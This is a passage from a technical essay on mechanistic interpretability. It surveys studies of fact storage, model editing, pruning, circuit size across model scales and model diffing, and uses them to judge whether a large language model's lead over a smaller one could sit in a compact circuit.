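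This figure has several limitations. The team did not measure the large model's advantage over a smaller one, and they had selected athletes whose sport the large model already identified correctly. They used mean ablation, and a circuit for the same task failed completely when Miller and colleagues used resample ablation. The simplified model also only has to choose among three sports, so it does not need the parts that make the full model name a sport.

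The team then looked inside the five layers, which have about 51,000 neurons. Google DeepMind's account of this work describes two hypotheses. According to the simpler one, individual neurons each detect a combination of first and last name, and then supply everything the model knows about that person. Three results contradicted it:

- Cutting the connections between the MLP layers hurt performance, so the later layers build on what the earlier ones compute.
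- The team measured how much each neuron mattered for nine facts about Michael Jordan. A neuron's importance for one fact barely predicted its importance for another. The only pair with a moderate correlation was the year he entered the NBA draft and the year he played in the Olympics.
- For the typical neuron with a direct effect on the sport, only about 23% of its special response to a full name arose in that neuron. The rest came from earlier layers.

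The other hypothesis was that the first of these layers scramble each name into an arbitrary code, and the later ones look up the code. If so, the sport should be unreadable until the lookup begins, but it became easier to read at a fairly steady rate from layer to layer. The early layers partly scrambled the names. The team thought a weaker version of the hypothesis might be true, but they could not find a good way to test it.

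One neuron in layer 5 responded more strongly to a baseball player than to another athlete in about 89% of comparisons. Replacing its activation with the average raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, roughly the same as lowering the probability of "baseball" from 85% to 75%. The neuron clearly contributes, but the model mostly still works without it. It also responded to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External Links".

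The team considered the attempt to reverse-engineer the lookup mostly a failure, though in hindsight they did not find this very surprising. Nothing about the name Tim Duncan suggests basketball, so the model has to store each athlete separately, and little in training favors storing such facts in a form people can read.

A gap experiment doesn't require anyone to understand the circuit, so this failure doesn't count against Nanda's proposal. The Michael Jordan result is more of a problem, because if different facts about one person depend on different neurons, a neuron circuit that covers one fact will miss most of the others. A circuit made of whole layers would include them all, but also a great deal that isn't needed to answer the questions.

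In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) constructed MLPs that store a chosen set of facts. Such networks could be useful for checking circuit searches, since the experimenter would know in advance where the facts are.

### Editing and erasing chosen facts

If researchers can change or remove one fact without disturbing others, that suggests the fact has a location of its own. Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called ROME, which treats the second weight matrix of an MLP layer as a table. The layer turns a subject into a key, a vector that identifies it, and the matrix turns the key into a value, a vector with information about the subject. To insert a new fact, ROME changes the matrix as follows:

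```
new W = W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ

k = the subject's key
C = a record of how keys usually vary, which limits the effect on other subjects
Λ = the correction needed to produce the new value
```

In a test on 10,000 records, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Such an edit is confined to a single matrix, but it changes practically all of that matrix's 10 million weights. A mask that keeps or removes individual weights could not pick out the fact in the same way.

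A successful edit also doesn't show where the original fact was stored. Ordinary fine-tuning succeeded 99.6% of the time in the same test. Bau Lab's *Factual Association* describes later experiments in which researchers could change a fact by editing weights outside the location indicated by causal tracing. An edit can add a stronger signal for the new answer and leave the old fact in place.

Experiments that erase facts give more direct evidence. In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) trained masks that remove weights from GPT-2 models. They trained the masks to make the model uncertain about a small set of target facts, such as that a cafe is a restaurant, while leaving its predictions for other facts and ordinary text unchanged and removing few weights.

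These are average results for seven sets of 11 to 19 facts in GPT-2 small. The numbers are changes in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so a large increase means much worse predictions:

| What was removed | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% of weights, chosen by the mask | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| 1.4% of weights, chosen at random | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
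| 4.7% of neurons, chosen by the mask | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |

The mask over weights was far more precise than the mask over neurons, probably because one neuron is involved in many facts. The method also worked on larger GPT-2 models, up to 1.5 billion parameters. After removing the knowledge, Bayazit and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a test of common-sense questions, and the models still did poorly on questions that needed it. This makes it less likely that the mask had merely blocked one way of expressing the knowledge.

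A small share of the weights can be necessary for chosen facts and nearly irrelevant to others. But removing weights tests only whether they are necessary, and the removed weights could not produce the facts by themselves. The masks also covered only the upper half of each model's layers, whereas causal tracing in GPT-2 XL had pointed to layer 15 of 48, in the lower half. The masks may therefore have removed weights that the model uses to retrieve the facts and left the stored facts in place.

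The masks also removed a large number of weights for so few facts. The upper half of GPT-2 small has about 42 million weights, so 1.4% is around 600,000, or some 40,000 for each fact. If each fact required 40,000 weights of its own, these layers could store only about 1,000 facts. GPT-2 small surely stores more than that. Either the masks removed many more weights than necessary, or the weights behind different facts overlap heavily. A trained mask also has enough freedom to find weights whose removal happens to disrupt a dozen facts, as explained earlier for masks that store answers.

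### What pruning removes first

Pruning means permanently setting some of a model's weights to zero, usually to reduce the computing resources needed to run it. If facts take up more of a model than other abilities do, they should be among the first things pruning damages. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) tested this on OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion parameters. They used SparseGPT, which chooses the weights to remove in each layer so that the layer's output on sample text changes as little as possible, and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate.

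The table shows how much they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value, for example from 60% to 57%:

| Task | Where the model finds the answer | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, question only | In its weights | 30% |
| WebQuestions, question only | In its weights | 40% |
| TriviaQA with a supporting passage | In the prompt or its weights | 50% |
| Natural Questions with a supporting passage | In the prompt or its weights | 60% |
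| Questions with a made-up answer in the passage | In the prompt only | 70% |
| Learning a linear rule from 32 examples | In the prompt only | 60% |
| Learning a decision tree from 32 examples | In the prompt only | 70% |

Using a smaller model had a similar effect. Among OPT models trained on the same amount of text, going from 30 billion parameters to 13 billion reduced accuracy on questions without a passage by more than 5%. With a passage, the accuracy of a 6.7-billion-parameter model stayed within 5% of the largest model's. Jin and colleagues conjecture that the number of parameters a model needs for facts grows in proportion to the number of independent facts, while learning from examples in the prompt may rely on a smaller, reusable mechanism.

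They also pruned the MLP and attention weights of LLaMA-13B separately. Removing 60% of the MLP weights reduced TriviaQA accuracy by 14 points more than removing 60% of the attention weights. This fits the idea that MLP layers store most of the facts, but the comparison is uneven because this model has about twice as many MLP weights as attention weights, so the same percentage removes about twice as many.

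Harder tasks also seem to tolerate less pruning. In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) removed the weights closest to zero, which many researchers had assumed were dispensable. Vicuna-7B could lose up to 14% of its weights with no drop on MMLU when the prompt included five solved examples, but losing 14% lowered its score when the prompt included none. Accuracy fell sooner on questions with four options than on those with two, and sooner when the model had to recall an answer than when the answer was in a passage.

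Part of the pattern with two and four options may come from how Yin and colleagues measured the damage. They divided the loss in accuracy by the original accuracy, without first subtracting the accuracy expected from guessing. Suppose a model scores 70% with two options and 50% with four, and pruning destroys all its knowledge. Its scores fall to the guessing rates of 50% and 25%, so it appears to lose 29% of its knowledge on the easier version and 50% on the harder one. The comparison between recalling an answer and reading it in a passage does not have this problem.

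In experiments on RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, the removed weights could also grow back during fine-tuning. Performance still stayed below that of the unpruned model, so those small weights had held something that fine-tuning did not replace.

Pruning studies show that recall deteriorates early, but they are weak evidence about the size of the smallest circuit that can answer a given set of questions. SparseGPT is designed to preserve each layer's output on general text. A search for a circuit that answers chemistry questions could discard what the model knows about law or football, so it might remove far more than 30% of the weights. The TriviaQA result gives only a rough upper limit on the necessary size, and that limit may be too low, because SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights while a circuit has to use the original ones. A 5% loss would also be half of the large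 model's lead over a smaller model whose accuracy was 10% lower.

The models in these two studies are now old. OPT-30B was trained on about 5.5 tokens per parameter and LLaMA-13B on 77, compared with roughly 4,400 for Qwen3-8B. A model trained on so much more data has probably filled more of its capacity, so pruning should damage its factual knowledge at least as early.

### How much a circuit could hold

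The number of facts a circuit can contain depends on how much information fits into its parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated in 2024, by training models on invented biographies, that a well-trained language model stores about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Morris and colleagues arrived at about 3.6 bits in 2025 by measuring how much random data models could memorize. The table uses the lower figure, and assumes that one fact takes 50 bits, enough to pick out one possibility among about a quadrillion:

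| What the circuit has to store | Bits | Parameters | Share of Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to 1,000 four-option questions | 2,000 | 1,000 | Practically nothing |
| 1 million facts | 50 million | 25 million | 0.3% |
| 10 million facts | 500 million | 250 million | 3% |
| 68 million facts | 3.4 billion | 1.7 billion | 21% |

With 3.6 bits per parameter, all the parameter counts would be 44% lower.

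A thousand parameters could hold the answers to a whole test, so storage limits don't rule out a tiny circuit for a fixed list of questions. A circuit that answers held-out questions has to contain most of the facts they could have covered. But even 10 million facts would fit in 3% of Qwen3-8B, and a circuit as large as the whole 1.7B model could store 68 million. MMLU covers broad subjects, but answering its questions probably doesn't take that many facts, particularly since rough knowledge is often enough to choose among four options.

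Capacity is a serious obstacle only if the circuit must preserve all of the large model's knowledge. Suppose both Qwen3 models stored as many facts as they could hold, and the large one stored every fact the small one did. A circuit that kept the small model's facts and 80% of the additional ones would need about 6.9 billion parameters, or 84% of the large model. This overstates the number of facts, because real models also use their parameters for grammar and reasoning, but it is still a reason not to expect a small circuit to carry the advantage on all kinds of factual questions at once.

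These figures are minimums for a network that stores only the required facts, but a circuit search can't move a model's knowledge into fewer parameters. In the sports task, choosing one of three sports for each of 1,500 athletes takes about 2,400 bits, which would fit in 1,200 parameters. The five MLP layers that look up the sport in Pythia 2.8B have 262 million, more than 200,000 times as many. Most of those parameters are presumably used for other facts. A finer search would remove some of them, but only ones the model doesn't need for recalling the athletes' sports, and the overlap in GPT-2 small suggests that many parameters are used for several facts at once.

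The facts of a subject such as chemistry would take up very little space, so the main obstacle to a compact circuit for that subject is probably the way the model arranges them.

### A large store that each question barely touches

The size of a shared circuit depends on how much the per-question circuits overlap. The table compares two invented cases in which each question needs 1% of a model's neurons. In the first, each question uses a random 1%. In the second, all questions share the same 0.9%, and each adds a random 0.1%.

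| Questions covered | Every circuit chosen at random | Mostly shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 40% |

The small per-question circuits that Wu and Barez found on MMLU are compatible with both cases. The limited evidence available suggests little overlap between circuits. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, few neurons recurred across the examples of a task, even though those tasks were much more uniform in structure than a knowledge test.

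Some models are designed to store facts separately from the rest of the network. A memory layer replaces an MLP layer with a large table of keys and values. The model compares its current vector with the keys, picks the few that match best, and adds only their values to the residual stream. With a million entries and 32 selected for each token, a token uses 0.003% of the table. Berges and colleagues at Meta built memory layers with up to 128 billion parameters (*Memory Layers at Scale*, 2024). Their models outperformed ordinary ones trained with more than twice as much computation, and the improvement was especially large on factual questions.

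Comparing such a model with a copy that lacks the table shows the ambiguity in Nanda's question. The model's advantage over the copy comes from the table, so we know exactly where that advantage is located. A circuit for a single 100-token question would need the ordinary part of the network and at most 3,200 of the million entries, while a circuit for held-out questions on every subject would need nearly all of the entries. If each entry helped with different questions, keeping half the table would preserve about half the advantage, and reaching a gap share of 80% would take about 80% of the entries.

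Mixture-of-experts models are a more common design with a similar property. They divide each MLP layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. One Qwen3 model of this kind has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Its base version scores about 81 on MMLU, level with the ordinary 14B model and eight points above the ordinary 4B model, even though the 4B model uses more parameters per token. Parameters that are unused for most tokens evidently contribute a lot to the score.

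A model that uses few parameters per token can still use many over a whole question. Each layer of that Qwen3 model has 128 experts, and the router picks 8 for each token. If it picked them at random, a 100-token question would use 99.8% of them. Real routers send related tokens to the same experts, so the actual share is probably lower, but a circuit that keeps every expert the question uses could still be large.

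It is also unclear how mixture-of-experts models arrange what they learn. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a five-layer mixture-of-experts model and an ordinary model that used the same number of parameters per token. They then trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder on one layer of both models. They found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 that belonged mainly to the ordinary model and 910 that belonged mainly to the mixture of experts. The mixture of experts does not seem to have used its additional parameters to store many more things. But both models were tiny, and the researchers did not test them for factual knowledge.

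The Qwen3-1.7B and 8B models have neither memory tables nor experts. If their MLP layers still work somewhat like a table, the number of neurons needed should keep growing as the questions become more varied. An experimenter could test this before attempting all of MMLU by finding neuron circuits for 10, 50 and 200 questions in a single subject and combining them. If the total stops growing at a few percent of the neurons, the combined circuit has a reasonable chance of answering new questions in that subject. If every additional question adds new neurons, a small shared circuit for that subject is unlikely, even if each question has its own tiny circuit.

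## What differs inside larger and smaller models

Most of the evidence so far comes from circuits in one model at a time, but the large model's advantage is a difference between two models. If the large model does the same things as the small one but with more parts, its circuits will be bigger but no better. If it has mechanisms the small model lacks, a circuit that accounts for the advantage has to include them.

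### The same task in models of different sizes

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four simple tasks: the John and Mary sentences, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, subject-verb agreement, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Pythia's developers published 154 snapshots of each model taken during training. For each snapshot, the researchers ranked the edges with EAP-IG, looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, and counted the heads and MLP layers in it.

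On the John and Mary task, models from 160 million parameters upwards used much the same algorithm. Some heads detect the repeated name, a second group passes this on, and a third copies the other name to the output or lowers the score of the repeated one. These known types of head generally accounted for more than half of the measured effect at each step, and for over 70% at the last step. The algorithm differed slightly between sizes. For example, the 160-million-parameter model did not use one type of head that the larger models used to detect repetition. During training, individual heads stopped performing their functions and others took over, without any drop in performance.

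Larger models tended to have more components in their circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components was 0.9 for the years task, 0.72 for the John and Mary sentences and for subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. Tigges and colleagues think that as models grow, more attention heads take on the same role, and that heads don't necessarily become more specialized.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. This range includes only six Pythia sizes, and with six points a correlation below about 0.81 is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers also averaged over all the snapshots, including early ones in which the models could not yet do the tasks. Larger models also usually have more components. The total number of heads and MLP layers rises from 54 in the smallest of these models to 1,056 in the largest, and its correlation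 with the number of parameters is 0.90. A circuit that always took up the same share of the components would therefore produce a correlation as high as any that Tigges and colleagues found.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, seem to have found the opposite. Their method trains masks over whole layers, heads and neurons at the same time. They report that Llama 3.1 8B allowed equally strong or stronger pruning than Llama 3.2 1B, and they conclude that scale adds redundancy. But they report the share of each model that they could remove, while Tigges and colleagues counted what was left. Adding up their layer-by-layer results gives the number of heads and MLP neurons in each circuit, with the share of the model's total in brackets:

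| Task and models | Heads, small model | Heads, large model | Neurons, small model | Neurons, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary, Llama 1B and 8B | 58 (11.3%) | 92 (9.0%) | 23,193 (17.7%) | 93,803 (20.4%) |
| Pronouns, Llama 1B and 8B | 32 (6.3%) | 56 (5.5%) | 25,320 (19.3%) | 87,728 (19.1%) |
| John and Mary, GPT-2 small and XL | 34 (23.6%) | 260 (21.7%) | 9,735 (26.4%) | 83,706 (27.2%) |
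| Pronouns, GPT-2 small and XL | 32 (22.2%) | 64 (5.3%) | 3,291 (8.9%) | 20,213 (6.6%) |
| Years, GPT-2 small and XL | 9 (6.3%) | 100 (8.3%) | 3,366 (9.1%) | 73,189 (23.8%) |

The larger model's circuit has more heads and more neurons in every row. The circuit makes up a smaller share of the larger model in six of the ten comparisons and a larger share in the other four. When sizes are expressed in the same units, the two studies mostly agree that larger models use more components for the same task, with no consistent trend in the share they use. Differences of a few percentage points mean little because Haider and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty on circuit size separately for each model and task.

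The growth looks even steeper when measured in parameters, because each neuron in the 8B model has twice as many as one in the 1B model. The neurons in the 8B model's John and Mary circuit together have up to 1.15 billion parameters, nearly as many as the whole 1B model, which can also do the task. The size of a circuit in a large model is therefore a poor guide to how many neurons or parameters the task requires, because it depends on how that model distributes the computation and how thoroughly the search removed duplicates.

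This is a problem for a gap experiment because the circuit has to include the large model's version of the abilities both models share, which is apparently bigger than the small model's version.

Neither study compared models on a task that only the larger one can do. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models can learn, and all but the smallest Pythia model ended up performing about equally well. Their results therefore show how circuits grow when larger models have almost no advantage over smaller ones.

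### A lead made of many rare skills

The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, which Nanda cited in the 2023 dialogue, is a theory of what the larger model's advantage consists of. It assumes that a language model's ability is made up of a huge number of separate skills, each of which a model either has or lacks. In this theory, training first adds the skills that help with the most tokens, and a larger model has room for more of the skills that help with only a few.

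If the usefulness of the skills falls off in a particular way, the theory explains why loss declines smoothly as models grow:

```
how often skill number k helps      p(k)  is proportional to  k^-(1 + α)
loss of a model with n skills       L(n)  ≈  L_min + c × n^-α
```

L_min is the loss no model can avoid, and c and α are constants. The second line follows from the first by adding up the frequencies of all the skills the model lacks, assuming that each missing skill raises the loss by the same amount whenever it would have helped. If the number of skills is proportional to the number of parameters, loss falls as a power of model size, which is roughly what developers observe. The curve is smooth, even though a model gains each skill all at once, because each skill contributes so little to the total.

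On this theory, a large model's lead over a small one is the sum of the skills that only the large one has. Suppose the small model has the 1,000 most useful skills, the large one has the top 5,000, and α is 0.08, which is close to early measurements for language models. To keep 80% of the lead on ordinary text, a circuit would need at least 2,560 of the 4,000 additional skills as well as the 1,000 basic ones, or 71% of the large model's skills. If each skill took up its own part of the network, a shared circuit for all text would be most of the model.

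For a single question, by contrast, the theory predicts that the large model succeeds because of one or a few skills that the small model lacks. A circuit for that question therefore needs only those skills and the basic ones the question uses. A circuit shared across one subject would be intermediate in size, depending on how many rare skills the subject's questions use. For facts, the theory leads to the same expectation as the comparison with a large table, because each fact helps with only a few questions.

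All of these predictions about circuits need an added assumption, because the theory describes which skills a network learns and in what order, but not where in the network they end up. A model could acquire a skill all at once and still spread it over every layer.

Later evidence on the theory is limited. Tigges and colleagues say their results support it, because Pythia models of different sizes learned the same tasks at about the same point in training. For example, the heads that copy the right name appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens at every size. All the models trained on the same data, so each common skill would have come up equally often. But this concerns the order in which models learn common skills, and has little bearing on whether a larger model's additional ability also consists of separate pieces. The main difficulty for the theory is still that Michaud and colleagues saw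 gradual improvement on most tokens, which could also mean that many abilities don't come in discrete units.

In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), Michaud and two co-authors studied where skills are located in a model. They wanted to turn a large general model into a small one that keeps a single narrow ability, which is close to cutting out a circuit. They found that skills often don't correspond exactly to any set of prunable components. They also trained networks on artificial tasks in which difficult skills build on simpler ones, and found that the networks sometimes needed broad training data to learn a narrow skill. If large language models work the same way, the circuit for a rare skill would have to include the more common skills it builds on.

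More encouragingly, the same paper found that pruning could still outperform distillation for making the small specialized model, and that a penalty during further training could help move the desired skill into fewer components. But these results show that further training can make an ability compact. Nanda's test is for whether the ability is already compact in the large model, and further training would change that model.

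### Looking for the differences directly

Another approach is to compare two models without choosing a task first. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, looked for kinds of text that one model predicts better than another. They recorded the probabilities that two models gave to each word in a collection of about 80 million words, including web pages, code, books and encyclopedia articles. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these probabilities and on a third model's description of each word in its context. The autoencoder groups words that are used in similar ways and on which the two models differ in similar ways. A language model named the groups, and the researchers checked the names.

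They compared 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2. In both families, the 13B model's average loss was lower by between 0.11 and 0.12 per word. These are some of the groups they found:

| Family | The 13B model predicts better | The 7B model predicts better |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Typography in books, bibliographic entries, dialect such as "carn't" | Tabs in stories, common idioms |
| OLMo 2 | Double commas in parish registers, "wood" written for "would", stage directions | References to original illustrations, file extensions of compressed archives |

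Where a text had "wood" in place of "would", the larger OLMo model typically gave the right word nearly five times as much probability as the smaller one. Rare spellings and the formatting of old records are plausible examples of the rare skills in the quantization model. But the smaller models did better on some rare formatting, which doesn't fit the idea that a larger model has all of a smaller one's skills and more. Tjuatja and Neubig describe the differences between sizes as noisy and less coherent than those between model families.

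Their method could not have found an advantage in factual knowledge spread across thousands of unrelated facts. It discards groups that have fewer than ten words or only a small typical difference between the models. If the 13B model can correctly predict the melting point of a particular metal, but that number appears only twice in the text, the fact won't form its own group. The method also uses only the models' output probabilities, so it doesn't show where in the larger model an advantage comes from.

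A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the activations of two models at once from one list of features. In principle, a feature that helps rebuild only one model's activations represents something the other model lacks. Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss such features because a shared feature reduces the reconstruction error more. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) therefore set aside some features for each model in advance.

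One comparison, between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, used 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers of the chat versions. A feature exclusive to Qwen controlled censorship and agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and one exclusive to Llama controlled claims of American superiority. A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek version of Qwen3-8B, revealed a mechanism in the OpenAI model for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. In artificial data with known differences, the new design found more of the features that belonged to only one model, but it usually also mislabeled more of the others.

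The models in the second pair differ in size, but also in developer, training data and design, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. Nobody seems to have published a crosscoder comparison of two model sizes from the same family on factual questions.

To test whether the features exclusive to Qwen3 8B are necessary for its advantage over Qwen3 1.7B, an experimenter could train a crosscoder on both models, ablate those features, and see whether the 8B model's MMLU score falls to the 1.7B model's level. The number of exclusive features would not measure the size of the advantage, since the experimenter decides how many to reserve. Some differences in knowledge would also be hard to detect this way. For instance, both models might have a feature for fluorine, while only the 8B model connects it correctly to electronegativity.

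### Sparse differences within one architecture

When one model was trained from another with the same architecture, researchers have repeatedly traced most of the difference between them to a small part of the network. In 2023, Panigrahi and colleagues compared language models before and after fine-tuning on a task. They searched for a small set of parameters and copied only those parameters' fine-tuned values into the original model. Copying about 0.01% of the parameters gave the original model more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance.

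This is a successful version of the transplant that Shlegeris suggested, although the 95% is a share of the fine-tuned model's performance, not of the gap between it and the original model. If the original model scores 50% by guessing on a two-option task and the fine-tuned one scores 90%, then 95% of that performance is 85.5%, which closes 89% of the gap. That would still pass Nanda's threshold easily.

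Mukherjee and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, updated only 5 to 30% of the parameters in the models they examined. Training only those parameters gave about the same accuracy as training all of them.

Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, chose the components first and then trained them. They used arithmetic word problems and worked in three steps:

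1. Compare a correct and an incorrect solution by the same model, and find the word at which the incorrect one goes wrong.
2. Train a mask to find the heads and neurons that favor the better word when their outputs are doubled.
3. Train only those components to prefer the better word.

The table shows accuracy on the test problems. In the last column, the researchers skipped the second step and let the training change any component:

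| Model | Components chosen | Before | Chosen components trained | Any component trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.59% | 41.1% | 52.5% | 53.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.17% | 80.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.25% | 73.9% | 79.4% | 80.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.44% | 74.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Changing a tiny part of a model was evidently enough to produce most of the improvement. But the choice of components had little effect on accuracy, since training without the mask worked about as well. The improvement is also narrow. The training and test problems came from the same 100 templates with different names and numbers, and MMLU scores hardly changed.

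The scores of the two Gemma models show how much of the gap between them closed when the smaller one was trained, a calculation Prakash and colleagues don't make. Before training, the 9B model led the 2B model by 39.6 points. Training 1.59% of the 2B model's components closed 29% of that gap, and LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that uses little compute, closed 42%. Neither method put anything from the 9B model into the 2B model, so part of the lead on these problems did not depend on having more parameters. The OLMo pair is unsuitable for this kind of comparison because the 13B model led by only 0.3 points.

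These findings don't carry over to models of different sizes, mainly because fine-tuning starts from a finished model. Each parameter in the fine-tuned model has a counterpart in the original, so an experimenter can subtract one from the other and see what changed. The 1.7B and 8B Qwen3 models have no such correspondence, which also makes transplants between sizes difficult. Before fine-tuning, a model usually has most of the ability already, and a few hundred or a few thousand examples only have to adjust how the model uses it. A sparse difference after fine-tuning shows how little the model had to change, but not how compactly it stores an ability that took trillions of tokens to learn.

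Two snapshots from one model's original training would be a better stand-in for a small and a large model, because their parameters correspond and the later snapshot has learned new facts as well as new behaviors. But the Pythia results suggest that the difference between them would not be sparse, since attention heads kept changing roles even when performance stayed the same.

### Small models inside large ones

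Some developers train a small model and a large one together as a single network. In MatFormer, a design Google used for its Gemma 3n models in 2025, the small model is part of the large one and uses only some of the neurons in each MLP layer. An experimenter can therefore turn the large model into the small one by switching off the other neurons.

Such a pair would remove several of the difficulties in Nanda's test. The mask would cover only the parts that the small model lacks. Turning them all off would leave the small model, so faithfulness would equal gap share. The small model was trained to work without those parts, so there would also be no need to argue about resample or mean ablation.

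The search would then look for the fewest additional neurons that keep 80% of the lead. Suppose the large model has 400,000 neurons and the small one uses half of them. The advantage would be concentrated if 5,000 of the other 200,000 were enough on held-out questions, and spread out if it took 150,000. The circuit would no longer need the large model's own version of shared abilities, because the small model supplies them.

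A result from a nested pair, in which the large model contains the small model's neurons plus additional ones, would be harder to apply to ordinary models. Training both sizes together encourages the shared neurons to store what is most widely useful and leaves rarer skills to the additional ones. Separately trained models have no such division, so the advantage might be easier to isolate in a nested pair. The shared neurons also receive different inputs when the additional ones are on. Some of the large model's knowledge could therefore be stored in the shared neurons but usable only with the help of a few additional ones, and the test would then attribute that knowledge entirely to those few.

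Meta similarly made Llama 3.2 1B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, but then trained it further, partly on the outputs of larger models. The parameters the two models once shared now differ, so switching off parts of the 8B model would not reproduce the 1B model. Nobody seems to have run the test on a truly nested pair either, although it needs no new methods and would avoid most of the arguments about ablation.
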